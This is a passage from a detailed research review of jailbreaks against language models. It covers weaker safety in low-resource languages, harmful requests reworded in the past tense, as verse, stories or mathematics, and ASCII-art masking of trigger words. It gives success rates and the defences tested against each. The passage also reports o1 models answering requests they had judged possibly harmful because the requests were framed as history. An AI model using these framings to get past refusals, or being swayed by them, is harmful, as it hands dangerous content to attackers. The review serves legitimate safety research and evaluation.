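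That is a large effect for 500 examples, but the training also reduced general ability. As they raised the unsafe share of the training data from 0% to 100%, the rate of safe answers rose from 60% to 91%, while accuracy on two tests of general ability fell from 47% to 35%. They attribute the drop to the training answers, most of which were brief refusals, and suggest using fuller explanations instead. The tests were small, with 30 questions per language in each, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

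They also tested the fine-tuned model only in languages it had been trained on. Better evidence about held-out languages comes from SeaLLM-v2, an open model tuned for Southeast Asian languages. In this model, at least, learning to refuse in Thai didn't carry over to Swahili. Its unsafe rate was 4% in Thai, 3% in Vietnamese and 6% in Javanese, but 30% in Swahili. It gave sensible replies to only about a third of the Swahili requests, and 85% of those replies were unsafe.

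### What later tests found

The clearest sign of improvement is in Zulu. Marx and Dunaiski tested seven commercial models from 2024 and early 2025 in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. GPT-4o therefore stayed at or below 10% in Zulu, compared with 53% for the 2023 GPT-4. The two studies used different requests, and Marx and Dunaiski had only 47, so each request changes their rates by about two percentage points. However, they kept only the requests whose meaning machine translation preserved best, which should have favoured the attacker.

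Their evidence on Swahili is weaker than they suggest. They contrast their low rates with 83% for ChatGPT in 2023, but Deng and colleagues got that figure in tests that used AIM. Without AIM the rate was 7.9%, so there had been little to fix.

Marx and Dunaiski also tested harmful conversations of several turns, which worked far more often, but low-resource languages gave the attacker no advantage in them. Machine-translated conversations succeeded 49% of the time in Zulu and 73% in English. When people conducted the conversations themselves, the Zulu rate rose to 62%, which Marx and Dunaiski attribute to better translation. The English rate also rose, by 15 points, although English needed no translation, so much of the gain probably came from people adapting to the model's replies.

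A much larger re-test found that some models are least safe in English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) sent the MultiJail requests ten times each to 61 configurations of commercial models, mostly the same 16 models at different randomness settings, and collected 1.9 million responses. Average attack success rates ranged from 2.3% for the safest Claude configuration to 28.1% for the least safe Grok one. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the older work would predict, but 22 configurations did worst in English, including every Grok and DeepSeek one. Across the Grok models, requests succeeded 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Incomprehension doesn't explain this gap, since only about 2% of Grok's responses showed it.

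(Marx and Dunaiski found DeepSeek safest in English. The two studies may have tested different versions of DeepSeek, and the smaller one had few requests.)

To separate the possible causes of a failure, Zhang, Patel and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing. They modelled the chance that model *j* responds safely to request *i* in language *L* as

P(safe) = σ( αᵢ [ (θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL) ] )

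Here σ turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is any remaining difficulty specific to that request in that language. α measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. After accounting for each language's general difficulty, they found that 44% of requests were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps tended to involve physical harms such as theft and weapons.

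Bad translation explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although it did distort some requests. In one MultiJail request, the phrase for hotwiring a car became "warm a car". Responses in low-resource languages also varied more between attempts, which probably makes repeated attempts more useful to an attacker.

Institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Britain, Kenya and elsewhere tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. People judged whether each response was safe and relevant. On average, 85% of responses passed for one model and 74% for the other, and results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes announced the test in February 2025 in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across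 Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

The models did worst on prompts that tried to override their instructions. In Swahili, Japanese and Korean, only about half of at least one model's responses to these prompts passed, though Swahili is the only low-resource language of the three. On privacy, English scored 8 points below the best other language on one model and 14 points below on the other.

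The institutes also compared an AI judge's ratings with human ratings, which differed on 19% of Japanese responses and 15% of Telugu ones. The judge often passed answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful content. A study that relies on an automatic judge can therefore undercount harmful answers in some languages more than in others.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Without a system prompt or Anthropic's additional production safeguards, 94.7% of the model's responses to harmful requests were harmless, and it refused no benign requests. With the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat service, 99.5% of responses to harmful requests were harmless, and the model refused 0.3% of benign requests. Because it refused so few benign requests, the model can't have scored well by refusing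 everything. But Anthropic pools the results for the seven languages, and none of them is low-resource by Deng and colleagues' definition, so the card can't show whether the model does worse in Swahili or Zulu.

The best evidence of a remaining gap is for Swahili, Javanese and Zulu, though its size depends on the model. DeepSeek-V3's 17% in Zulu was the highest rate that Marx and Dunaiski found for plain translation. Grok's non-reasoning configurations averaged at least 18.8% in every language that Zhang, Patel and colleagues tested, but they did worst in English, so their failures in Swahili and Javanese don't show that those languages lag. The GPT models averaged only 4% to 7% across all ten languages, so their gap is probably several percentage points. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested 12 languages in India and found that models were still consistently less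 safe in languages with fewer resources. None of these re-tests included Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani.

### More safety data, or better transfer?

If models now refuse more reliably in Zulu, developers may have added safety data in more languages, or larger models may carry over more of what they learn in English. Experiments by Deng and colleagues show that added data can work. SeaLLM-v2 is consistent with that explanation, since it was safe in the languages its developers had tuned it for and unsafe in others. Added data probably explains a good part of any improvement in Arabic or Korean, which developers have commercial reasons to cover.

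Safety training in the language itself is a less convincing explanation for Zulu. If safety training outside English covers only a handful of high-resource languages, as the Frontier Model Forum reports, then Zulu has probably gained mostly by transfer from training in other languages. Research on models' internal workings makes this plausible. Researchers have found a direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it reads) that controls whether it refuses. *Minionese* (2026) describes work in 14 languages in which this direction carried over from one language to another. According to that work, jailbreaks persisted because the model separated harmful requests from harmless ones less clearly outside English.

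On that account, a model that understands Zulu better should also refuse harmful requests in Zulu more reliably, even without Zulu safety data. But *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) makes the opposite claim in its title. If the model already represents the harm but fails to act on it, better understanding alone may not help, and developers would have to train the refusal itself.

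Grok's results fit neither explanation well. If refusal starts in English and spreads imperfectly, English should be the safest language, and extra data in other languages should at most make them as safe as English. Zhang, Patel and colleagues don't identify a mechanism, but they suggest that developers may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently. A filter outside the model could also cause some of the differences between languages, and the Frontier Model Forum says it remains unclear whether failures outside English come from the model, the filters or both.

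Developers could settle much of this by publishing which languages their safety data covers. If they don't, researchers could give open models of several sizes the same English safety training and test them in Zulu. If the larger models refused harmful requests more reliably, the improvement would come from English safety training carrying over to Zulu.

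## Restating the request: past tense, verse and mathematics

Some transformations change only the framing, so that a request for instructions becomes a question about history, a poem or a mathematics problem. The words stay readable without decoding or translation.

| Framing | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Plain | How do people bake bread? |
| Past tense | How did people bake bread? |
| Verse | Tell how the flour and the water meet, and how a loaf turns golden in the heat. |
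| Mathematics | Let S be the set of steps that turn flour, water and yeast into a loaf. Find an order in which they work. |

A few lines of code can't reliably restate a request in these ways, so attackers usually have a second language model write the new version. None of these rewrites is invertible. They are also hard to detect with a filter. The perplexity filter that blocked most Caesar-shifted text flags improbable text, and a question about how people used to bake bread is ordinary English.

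### The past tense on ten models

Andriushchenko and Flammarion released the best-known study of such a rewrite in 2024 and published it the next year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten kinds of harm, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each one twenty times as a question about the past. They counted the attack on a request as successful if any of the twenty attempts worked.

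Three judges evaluated the same answers. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how fully it carried out the original request. Llama-3 70B was prompted to pass only answers with specific details, and a simple rule checked for the wording of refusals. A repeat of the experiment used the future tense.

| Model | Plain request (GPT-4 judge) | Past (GPT-4 judge) | Past (Llama-3 judge) | Past (rule) | Future (GPT-4 judge) |
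| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 80% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 73% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 61% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 32% | 11% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 68% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 70% | 39% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 79% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 50% | 77% | 45% |
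| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 82% | 56% |

The results vary a good deal by judge, and Claude's rate could be 25% or 61%. The rule-based judge is the least trustworthy of the three, since it counted 34% of GPT-4o mini's answers to plain requests as jailbreaks, while GPT-4 counted 1%. But even the Llama-3 judge, which gave the lowest past-tense rate for every model, showed a large increase for GPT-4o from a 1% rate on plain requests. Llama-3 8B was the most resistant model, helped by a system prompt that encouraged it to refuse.

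Andriushchenko and Flammarion also compared the past tense with adversarial suffixes that a search program had found using Vicuna. With Llama-3 as the judge, the suffixes worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of requests to GPT-4o, while the past tense worked on 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% for GPT-4o. They take this as a sign that newer models are patched against known attacks but remain vulnerable to new ones. Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, so its suffixes may simply work better on GPT-3.5. But the results for R2D2, an open model trained specifically against suffix attacks, support their interpretation, because the past tense worked on it almost every time.

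### The requests that held out

On GPT-4o, one rewording was enough for 57% of the requests, but all twenty failed for 12 of the 100, so rewording must have been much less likely to work on those 12 than on the rest. A request with a 3.4% chance of success per attempt has about an even chance of failing all twenty times, which suggests that most of the 12 had chances of a few percent or less.

It is less certain whether any of them would have resisted every rewording. If each attempt had a 3.4% chance of success, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeded. Andriushchenko and Flammarion made a hundred attempts on each of 50 requests from AdvBench, and GPT-4o eventually answered all 50. The requests were different, but the result shows that twenty failures are weak evidence of safety.

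For most models, the attack worked nearly every time on requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm. It worked less well on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because those requests contain words that trigger a refusal by themselves. It was also less effective on very specific requests, such as a poem glorifying a particular event. This makes sense because a question about the past asks for an account of what people did, which can serve as instructions for a method but doesn't supply the requested poem.

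### Future tense and reasoning models

The future tense worked less often than the past tense on every model, though on most it still worked far more often than a plain request. Any unusual phrasing therefore seems to help the attacker somewhat, and the past tense helps further. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nearly all of the effect comes from the past tense, as the future tense worked on only 5% of requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data has a gap or that models tend to treat questions about the past as harmless, and either explanation would produce this pattern.

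The o1 models give some support to the idea that language models treat questions about the past as harmless. OpenAI released them in September 2024 as its first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It had trained that reasoning on its usage policies. In the successful jailbreaks, the summary of the reasoning often mentioned that the request might be harmful, but the model answered anyway because the question was historical.

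o1 also came with an input filter, which blocked 78% of the plain requests and only 27% of the past-tense ones. Nobody had tuned the rewordings against that filter, so the same change of tense got past two separate defences.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion caution that many of the o1 answers counted as jailbreaks were of little use to an attacker. When asked for a harmful article, the model might give general advice on how people write such articles, and a recipe might lack details. They conclude that o1's reasoning made its answers less informative without making it refuse much more often, and that researchers should measure the usefulness of answers more carefully.

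### Training against the past tense

The same paper shows that a developer can remove this weakness through training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They mixed in varying proportions of ordinary conversations so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. They measured over-refusal with 100 borderline but harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

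| Refusals in the training data | Past-tense success rate | Over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

With the 5% mix, the attack stopped working, but the model refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests. The 2% mix is arguably the better result, as it cut the attack's success rate by two thirds and added three refusals per hundred harmless requests. Each mix had the same number of rewordings, so the lower over-refusal came from adding more ordinary conversation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that still more data would improve the trade-off.

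The test requests were new to the model, but the same rewriter had put them into the same tense as the training requests. The result shows that refusal of past-tense requests carries over to new topics. It does not show whether refusal would carry over to the future tense or to any other framing.

Such a fix is likely to make models refuse some harmless questions about history. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes a more general jailbreak defence for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. The defence made all three models tested refuse more harmless questions, and questions about historical events were one of only two categories affected in every model.

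### Repairing the model from the inside

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that refusal carries over between languages better than between tenses because a model represents the same idea similarly in English and French but has to represent past and present differently. In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) looked for that difference inside four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

A language model contains hundreds of attention heads, small components that each pass information from some words to others. Park and colleagues traced which heads contributed when a past-tense request got an answer and which contributed when it failed, and kept those that appeared only in the successes. They found eleven in Llama 3.1 8B. Switching them off cut the success rate from 42% to 29%, while switching off random heads cut it by only a point or two. A simple classifier could tell past from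 present tense 77% of the time using the output of one of these heads, so the heads seem to carry information about tense, though not very cleanly.

Their repair, ASGuard, has two stages. It first learns a set of multipliers for each suspect head, replacing the head's output H with

H′ = H ⊙ s

where s holds one multiplier for each number in the output and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Training adjusts only s, until the model refuses the past-tense requests. The second stage fine-tunes the whole model to refuse while the multipliers are in place, then removes them. The idea is that a model that has to learn refusal without its usual route for tense will rely on some sturdier route, and keep it afterwards.

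Park and colleagues also tried the earlier paper's 5% recipe on the same models. They measured over-refusal with harmless prompts chosen to be hard to tell from harmful ones.

| Model | Attack success: before | 5% recipe | ASGuard | Over-refusal: before | 5% recipe | ASGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 21% | 8% | 28.9% | 50.8% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% | 47% | 8% | 12.9% | 38.8% | 70.5% |
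| Gemma 2 9B | 38% | 0% | 19% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 88.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% | 21% | 9% | 43.5% | 57.9% | 69.2% |

The defense that had worked well on GPT-3.5 Turbo did very little on Qwen. On Gemma it stopped the attack but cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from 72 to 43. ASGuard was more consistent and left general knowledge intact.

Park and colleagues' own figures make it hard to accept their description of ASGuard as a precise repair that keeps over-refusal low. With ASGuard, Llama's refusal rate on the harmless prompts rose from 29% to 67%, and Qwen's rose from 13% to 71%. Rival methods that didn't raise over-refusal mostly did little to stop the attack, and the best of them on Qwen only reduced its success rate to 30%. ASGuard's low attack success rates probably also overstate its protection, because the training and test prompts came from the same 100 requests.

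### Verse

By late 2025 researchers had moved from changing a request's tense to changing its style. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote twenty harmful requests as poems in English or Italian and sent each one once to 25 models from nine companies. On average the poems succeeded 62% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all twenty, GPT-5 nano answered none, and the three Claude models each answered between 10% and 45%.

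The researchers also tested a reusable version of the method, which doesn't need a person to write a poem for each request. They gave the model DeepSeek-R1 five of their own poems as examples of style and had it turn 1,200 requests from a standard safety benchmark into verse. These conversions succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 8% for the same requests in prose. This comparison is more useful than the results for the handwritten poems, because every converted poem has a prose original and nobody picked the requests to suit the method.

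The increase varied widely between companies. Verse raised the rate from 10% to 72% on DeepSeek's models and from 9% to 66% on Google's, but only from 2% to 9% on OpenAI's and from 2% to 5% on Anthropic's. The title calls the method universal, meaning that it has some effect on every company's models, but the effect on OpenAI's and Anthropic's is small. Within a family, the smaller models often refused more. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues suggest that a small model may fail to work out the request behind a metaphor, which would be another case of the capability floor.

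Three open models judged the answers by majority vote, and people checked 600 of them. All three judges were also among the models tested, and one had written the 1,200 poems. The rubric is also broad, because it counts any answer that goes along with a harmful request, even if the answer contains nothing usable.

### Stories

The same lab in Rome extended the method to fiction. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) hid harmful requests in 40 short science fiction stories. They then asked models to analyze the stories in the manner of Vladimir Propp, a Russian folklorist who divided folktales into standard plot functions. The attack succeeded 71.3% of the time across 26 models, 25 of which had also been tested with the poems.

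| Model | Prose | Automatic verse | Handwritten verse | Stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 67% | 100% | 86% |
| Qwen3-Max | 3% | 55% | 90% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5% | 43% | 70% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 10% | 45% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 1% | 10% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 6% | 10% | 43% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1% | 1% | 0% | 38% |

Failure rates rose most from verse to stories among the models that had resisted verse. GPT-5 nano refused every handwritten poem but failed on more than a third of the stories.

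However, two features that have little to do with style make the stories a stronger attack. Each story already contains some of the harmful material, which the model then expands on, and the request for an analysis gives the model a legitimate-looking task. The method is therefore closer to role play and competing objectives than to a plain rewrite. The paper's numbers are also unclear, because it labels some of its breakdowns as covering only the ten best prompts but gives the same 71.3% overall for those as for the full set.

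Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues conclude that a developer can't solve the problem by adding a filter for each style, because there are too many literary forms to list.

### What in a poem does the work

In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) studied which features of a poem matter. Their one test model, the open Qwen3-14B, gave harmful answers to 10% of the prose requests and 47% of the same requests in verse. In 30 pairs of poem and prose, they removed one device at a time (rhyme, metre, sound patterns or imagery) from the poem and added it to the prose, then checked whether the model's response changed.

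No single device proved necessary or sufficient. On average, changing one flipped about 16% of the responses. Removing rhyme turned 5 of 30 poems towards refusal, and adding rhyme to prose made 7 of 30 requests succeed. But the researchers found that those seven succeeded because of word choice rather than the rhyme itself, since they had replaced blunt, incriminating words with milder ones to make the lines rhyme. When they tested vocabulary directly, moving the blunt words from the prose into the poems changed the outcomes, but swapping neutral words didn't. They conclude that a poem works by accumulating oddities of style while avoiding the words that the model has learned to refuse.

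They also found that the model distinguishes poems from prose. Using the model's attention patterns, a simple classifier could tell the two apart with 98.5% accuracy. The same kind of classifier correctly predicted whether the answer would be harmful only about two thirds of the time. Attention is only part of what the model computes, so there may be a clearer sign of harm elsewhere in the model.

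This is early evidence from 60 texts and one model, but it fits the earlier finding that the past tense does worst on requests full of incriminating words. Removing such words can't fully explain why the past tense works, because a reworded question usually keeps its incriminating nouns and changes little besides the verb, and GPT-4o answered anyway. Verse may therefore get through because it removes the words that trigger refusal, and the past tense because it makes those words look like history.

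### Mathematics

A mathematical restatement is further from ordinary language than a poem. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) compared two ways of restating requests mathematically. In the first, GPT-4.1 mini rewrote each request as a real problem in set theory, formal logic or quantum mechanics. In the second, a fixed rule added mathematical decoration without changing the wording, for example by scattering symbols through the sentence or splitting it into the terms of a sum.

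On the 159 requests of HarmBench, another public test set, the model-written problems succeeded 46.3% of the time, the rule-based versions 11.0%, and the plain requests 10.0%. These averages aren't directly comparable, because the researchers tested the rule-based versions on only four of their eight models. On those four, the rates work out at about 56%, 11% and 8%, so the model-written problems lead by more than the overall averages suggest. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rule-based versions succeeded less often than the plain requests, at 0% to 3% against 11%.

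So mathematical notation by itself does very little, and the rewriting seems to matter. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita acknowledge that the two kinds of prompt also differ in length, complexity and format. The prompts also came with different instructions to the target model, which could account for part of the gap. A small OpenAI model judged all the answers, and no human checked its judgments.

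The capability floor shows up here too. Vicuna, which is weak at mathematics, answered 21% of the quantum mechanics problems and 22% of the plain requests, so the rewrite gained the attacker nothing. Among stronger models, the newest ones differed sharply:

| Model | Plain, HarmBench | Mathematics, HarmBench | Plain, JailbreakBench | Mathematics, JailbreakBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 13% | 50–60% | 10% | 53–70% |
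| GPT-5 | 3% | 13–32% | 5% | 25–52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16% | 58–67% | 11% | 61–70% |

OpenAI's defenses evidently improved between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5, partly through an input filter that rejects some requests about biology and weapons before the model sees them. The size of the improvement depends on the test set, and the attack still succeeded 52% of the time on JailbreakBench. Bethany and colleagues had already reported a 73.6% success rate across 13 models in 2024 with MathPrompt, which restates requests as set theory problems.

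### Does a fix for tense help with anything else?

Verse, stories and mathematics all worked on models released well after the past-tense study, so changes of framing remained a weakness. The later studies do not show whether developers had fixed the past tense in particular, because none of them tested it on the same models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe fixes, as do Park and colleagues, but these were the researchers' own experiments and do not show what OpenAI or Anthropic trained into later products.

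The past tense still works on some recent systems. In *PAST2HARM*, Mukhopadhyay (2026) used it to get forbidden pictures out of three image generators, two of them current products from Google and OpenAI. The future tense worked less well, as the earlier study had found for text. The method adjusts the wording after each refusal, so it is more than a fixed rewrite.

Park and colleagues ran one direct test of whether training a model against past-tense attacks also protects it against other rewordings. They took the Llama model trained with ASGuard against the past tense and attacked it with LogiBreak, which restates requests in formal logic. The attack's success rate fell from 30% to 15%, close to the 13% they got by training against LogiBreak itself. The model may have learned a defense that also works on a framing absent from its ASGuard training, or it may refuse more requests of every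 kind. The second explanation is plausible because the model now refused two thirds of the difficult harmless prompts. Telling the two apart would require testing it on harmless problems in formal logic.

Several of these methods have been tried on GPT-5. It gave harmful answers to 6% of the automatic poems, 43% of the stories, and between 13% and 52% of the mathematics problems, depending on the formalism and the test set. The requests and judges varied, and the stories had extra help. The poetry study tested models already on the market, so GPT-5's resistance to verse must have come from OpenAI's earlier safety work rather than from a response to the study. That earlier work covered verse much better than mathematics.

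## ASCII art and word masking

Verse seems to get past refusals partly by leaving out the words that trigger them. Masking leaves those words out on purpose. The attacker hides only the words likely to trigger a refusal, keeps the rest of the request in plain language, and gives the model some way to work out what is missing. In ArtPrompt, the best-known version, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) hid a word by drawing it in ASCII art, which makes pictures out of typed characters. Applied to the bread question, the method would produce "How do people bake ____?" with a drawing of the missing word:

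```
####   ####   #####   ###   ####
#   #  #   #  #      #   #  #   #
####   ####   ####   #####  #   #
#   #  #  #   #      #   #  #   #
####   #   #  #####  #   #  ####
```

With masking, the model can often guess the missing word from the rest of the sentence, whereas a cipher hides the whole request and leaves a model that can't read it with no other clues. The attacker must also decide what to mask. Swapping letters for look-alikes is different because it disguises a word but leaves it in the sentence. Email spammers used a similar trick to masking when they put words into images that text filters couldn't read.

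### How badly models read the drawings

Jiang and colleagues first built a benchmark, the Vision-in-Text Challenge. One part has 8,424 single letters and digits in 234 fonts, and the other has 8,000 strings of two to four characters in ten fonts. GPT-4 did best but named only a quarter of the single characters. No model got more than about 3% of the strings fully right. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning helped very little.

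ArtPrompt has two steps. The attacker masks the words of a request one at a time, skipping words like "the". A program then draws the masked word as ASCII art, and the prompt combines the masked sentence with the drawing and directions for reading it. The researchers tested this on 50 requests from AdvBench. GPT-4 rated the harm in each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

| Model | Reads one character | Reads a string | Plain request succeeds | ArtPrompt, best font | ArtPrompt, any font |
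| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.5% | 0.1% | 0% | 72% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 25.2% | 3.3% | 0% | 16% | 32% |
| Claude 2 | 11.2% | 0.3% | 0% | 20% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 13.0% | 0.3% | 6% | 60% | 76% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 14% | 20% |

The last column is a best-of-n rate, because letting the attack use any font amounts to giving it several attempts. A model's ability to read ASCII art doesn't predict the attack's success here. GPT-4 read single characters nearly twice as well as GPT-3.5, yet ArtPrompt worked on GPT-4 less than half as often.

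### Does the picture matter?

Jiang and colleagues explain that drawings a model can't read can still get a request past its refusals because the model can infer the hidden word from the context. That is plausible, since few words could sensibly complete the bread question.

The choice of fonts probably also explains part of the paradox. The single-character scores are averages over 234 fonts, while ArtPrompt mostly used a few that all the models read relatively well. Two of these, *keyboard* and *cards*, print the ordinary letter on a drawn key or playing card, so a model could pick out the letters without recognizing any shapes. In one published exchange, GPT-4 spelled all eleven letters of the hidden word correctly. That would be very unlikely at its benchmark accuracy, though the rest of the sentence also made the word easy to guess.

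Legibility makes some difference. The average success rate across the five models fell from 52% to 38% with fonts that the models read badly, and to 31% with the letters stacked vertically. Because the attack still often works in fonts the models can barely read, they must get much of the information from somewhere other than the ASCII art. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to read ASCII art, which raised its accuracy on single characters from 10% to 72% and lowered the attack's success rate from 72% to 64%. That drop is only four requests out of 50, though the researchers take it as a sign that such training could protect models.

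In *ArtPerception*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) assumed that an attack works better when the model can read the drawing. They first tested each model on harmless strings of random letters, which it couldn't guess from context, using 20 fonts, two orientations and several prompt styles. Llama 3 8B read 64.5% of the strings in the keyboard font and almost none in many others. Giving it one letter as a hint raised the best score to 73.5%. For all four open models tested, the best font was either keyboard or cards.

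Across eight of these set-ups on Llama 3 8B, better reading of the picture correlated with more harmful answers (0.80) and a higher attack success rate (0.72), but not significantly with whether the model answered at all. The sample is small and covers only one model, but the pattern suggests that removing the word gets the request past refusal and the picture helps the model answer the right question. A cleaner test would send the masked sentence without any picture and judge the answers against the original request.

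### ArtPerception on newer models

The attack itself uses the best set-up from the reading test. GPT-4o mini ranks the words in each request by how incriminating they are, a program draws the top two, and the attacker sends a single prompt. By Yang and colleagues' count, ArtPrompt can need up to 150 prompts. These are the success rates on 160 requests:

| Model | Plain request | ArtPrompt | ArtPerception |
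| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.3% | 11.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.0% | 11.9% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 4.1% | 26.9% | 29.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.0% | 42.5% | 45.6% |

ArtPerception's gain over ArtPrompt is large only on Llama 3, and much of it comes from choosing the right words to hide. With a cruder way of choosing them, it succeeded 16% of the time there. On Mistral, plain requests succeeded about as often as masked ones.

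The researchers then tested commercial models with the settings they had found for Llama 3. ArtPerception succeeded on 41% of requests to GPT-4o, 25% to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 61% to DeepSeek-V3. Without knowing how often the same models comply when the requests are written plainly, it is hard to say how much the drawings contributed, especially for DeepSeek.

### Defences that screen or rewrite the prompt

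Jiang and colleagues tested ArtPrompt against three defences. One of them, a perplexity filter, lowered the average success rate only from 52% to 50%. Morse code had also got past such a filter, probably because Morse code and ASCII art both repeat a few characters, which makes them easy to predict.

Retokenization, a defense that splits the text into unusual pieces before the model reads it, left ArtPrompt's average attack success rate at 52%. The rate fell from 78% to 54% on GPT-3.5 but rose from 32% to 56% on GPT-4. The ArtPrompt paper suggests that the extra spaces may act as a new font for the ASCII art.

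Paraphrasing, in which GPT-3.5 rewrites the prompt before the target model sees it, worked best and cut the average success rate to 39%. Most of the drop came from Claude, which fell from 52% to 8%, and Gemini, which fell from 76% to 52%. The rate rose slightly on GPT-4 and Llama 2. The proposed explanation is that paraphrasing disturbs the layout of the drawing. If so, the attack often worked even when the drawing was damaged, which again suggests that models were inferring the word from context.

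Separate classifiers did somewhat better against ArtPerception. Microsoft's Azure content filter reduced the attack's success rate from 41% to 25% on GPT-4o and from 25% to 10% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But a classifier may have as much trouble with the drawing as the main model does. *Read Over the Lines* (2024) reports that words in ASCII art reliably get past toxicity detectors, including ones built on language models.

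### After publication

Jiang and colleagues said they would release their code and prompts to help others test models. Their ethics statement doesn't mention warning developers first, and no developer appears to have publicly announced a fix for ArtPrompt.

Later tests suggest that commercial models became much more resistant anyway. *PUZZLED* (Ahn and Lee, 2025) re-ran ArtPrompt on models available in mid-2025, and *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents* (2026) covers newer models. The table compares their results with the original best-font results, which are closer to a single attempt than the any-font results.

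| Tested by | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-4: 16% | Claude 2: 20% | Gemini Pro: 60% |
| Ahn and Lee | GPT-4.1: 1.2% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 4.8% | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 25.4% |
| *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents* | GPT-5.2: 0.3% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 0% | Gemini 3 Pro: 12.7% |

The tests used different requests and judges, so the exact sizes of the drops mean little, but the attack's success rate fell on all three companies' models. Some attempts may have failed because the model misread the drawing, not because it refused. The attack may also be easy to revive. On GPT-4o, Ahn and Lee measured a 6.7% success rate for ArtPrompt, while ArtPerception, with two well-chosen words hidden, reached 41% under a stricter scoring rule.

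Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, look more vulnerable. In *ASCII Attack*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran ArtPrompt on eleven of them and got an average success rate of 36.5%. The rate was 5% on Gemma 3 1B and 74% on Gemma 3 27B, which is consistent with a capability floor. The average also depended heavily on the judge, and ranged from 3% to 21% with the other four judges. The judge that gave the 36.5% figure also rated 42% of answers harmful when the questions were plain ones on the same topics. Those questions were more analytical than ArtPrompt's requests, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but 36.5% is poor evidence that hiding a word helped.

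Gu and colleagues' own attack surrounds a readable request with ASCII characters and presents it as artwork. It succeeded 60% of the time under the same judge, so attacks on these models evidently can work without hiding a word. But the prompt also adds details and a respectable-looking task, which makes it more like role play than masking.

### Other ways to hide a word

An attacker can replace the picture with another kind of clue. SATA, a method that Dong and colleagues published in late 2024, either hides the word in a list and gives its position or supplies an encyclopedia-style description. Ahn and Lee turn several hidden words into a word search, an anagram or a crossword, with hints. They compared these methods on the 520 AdvBench requests:

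| What replaces the hidden words | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
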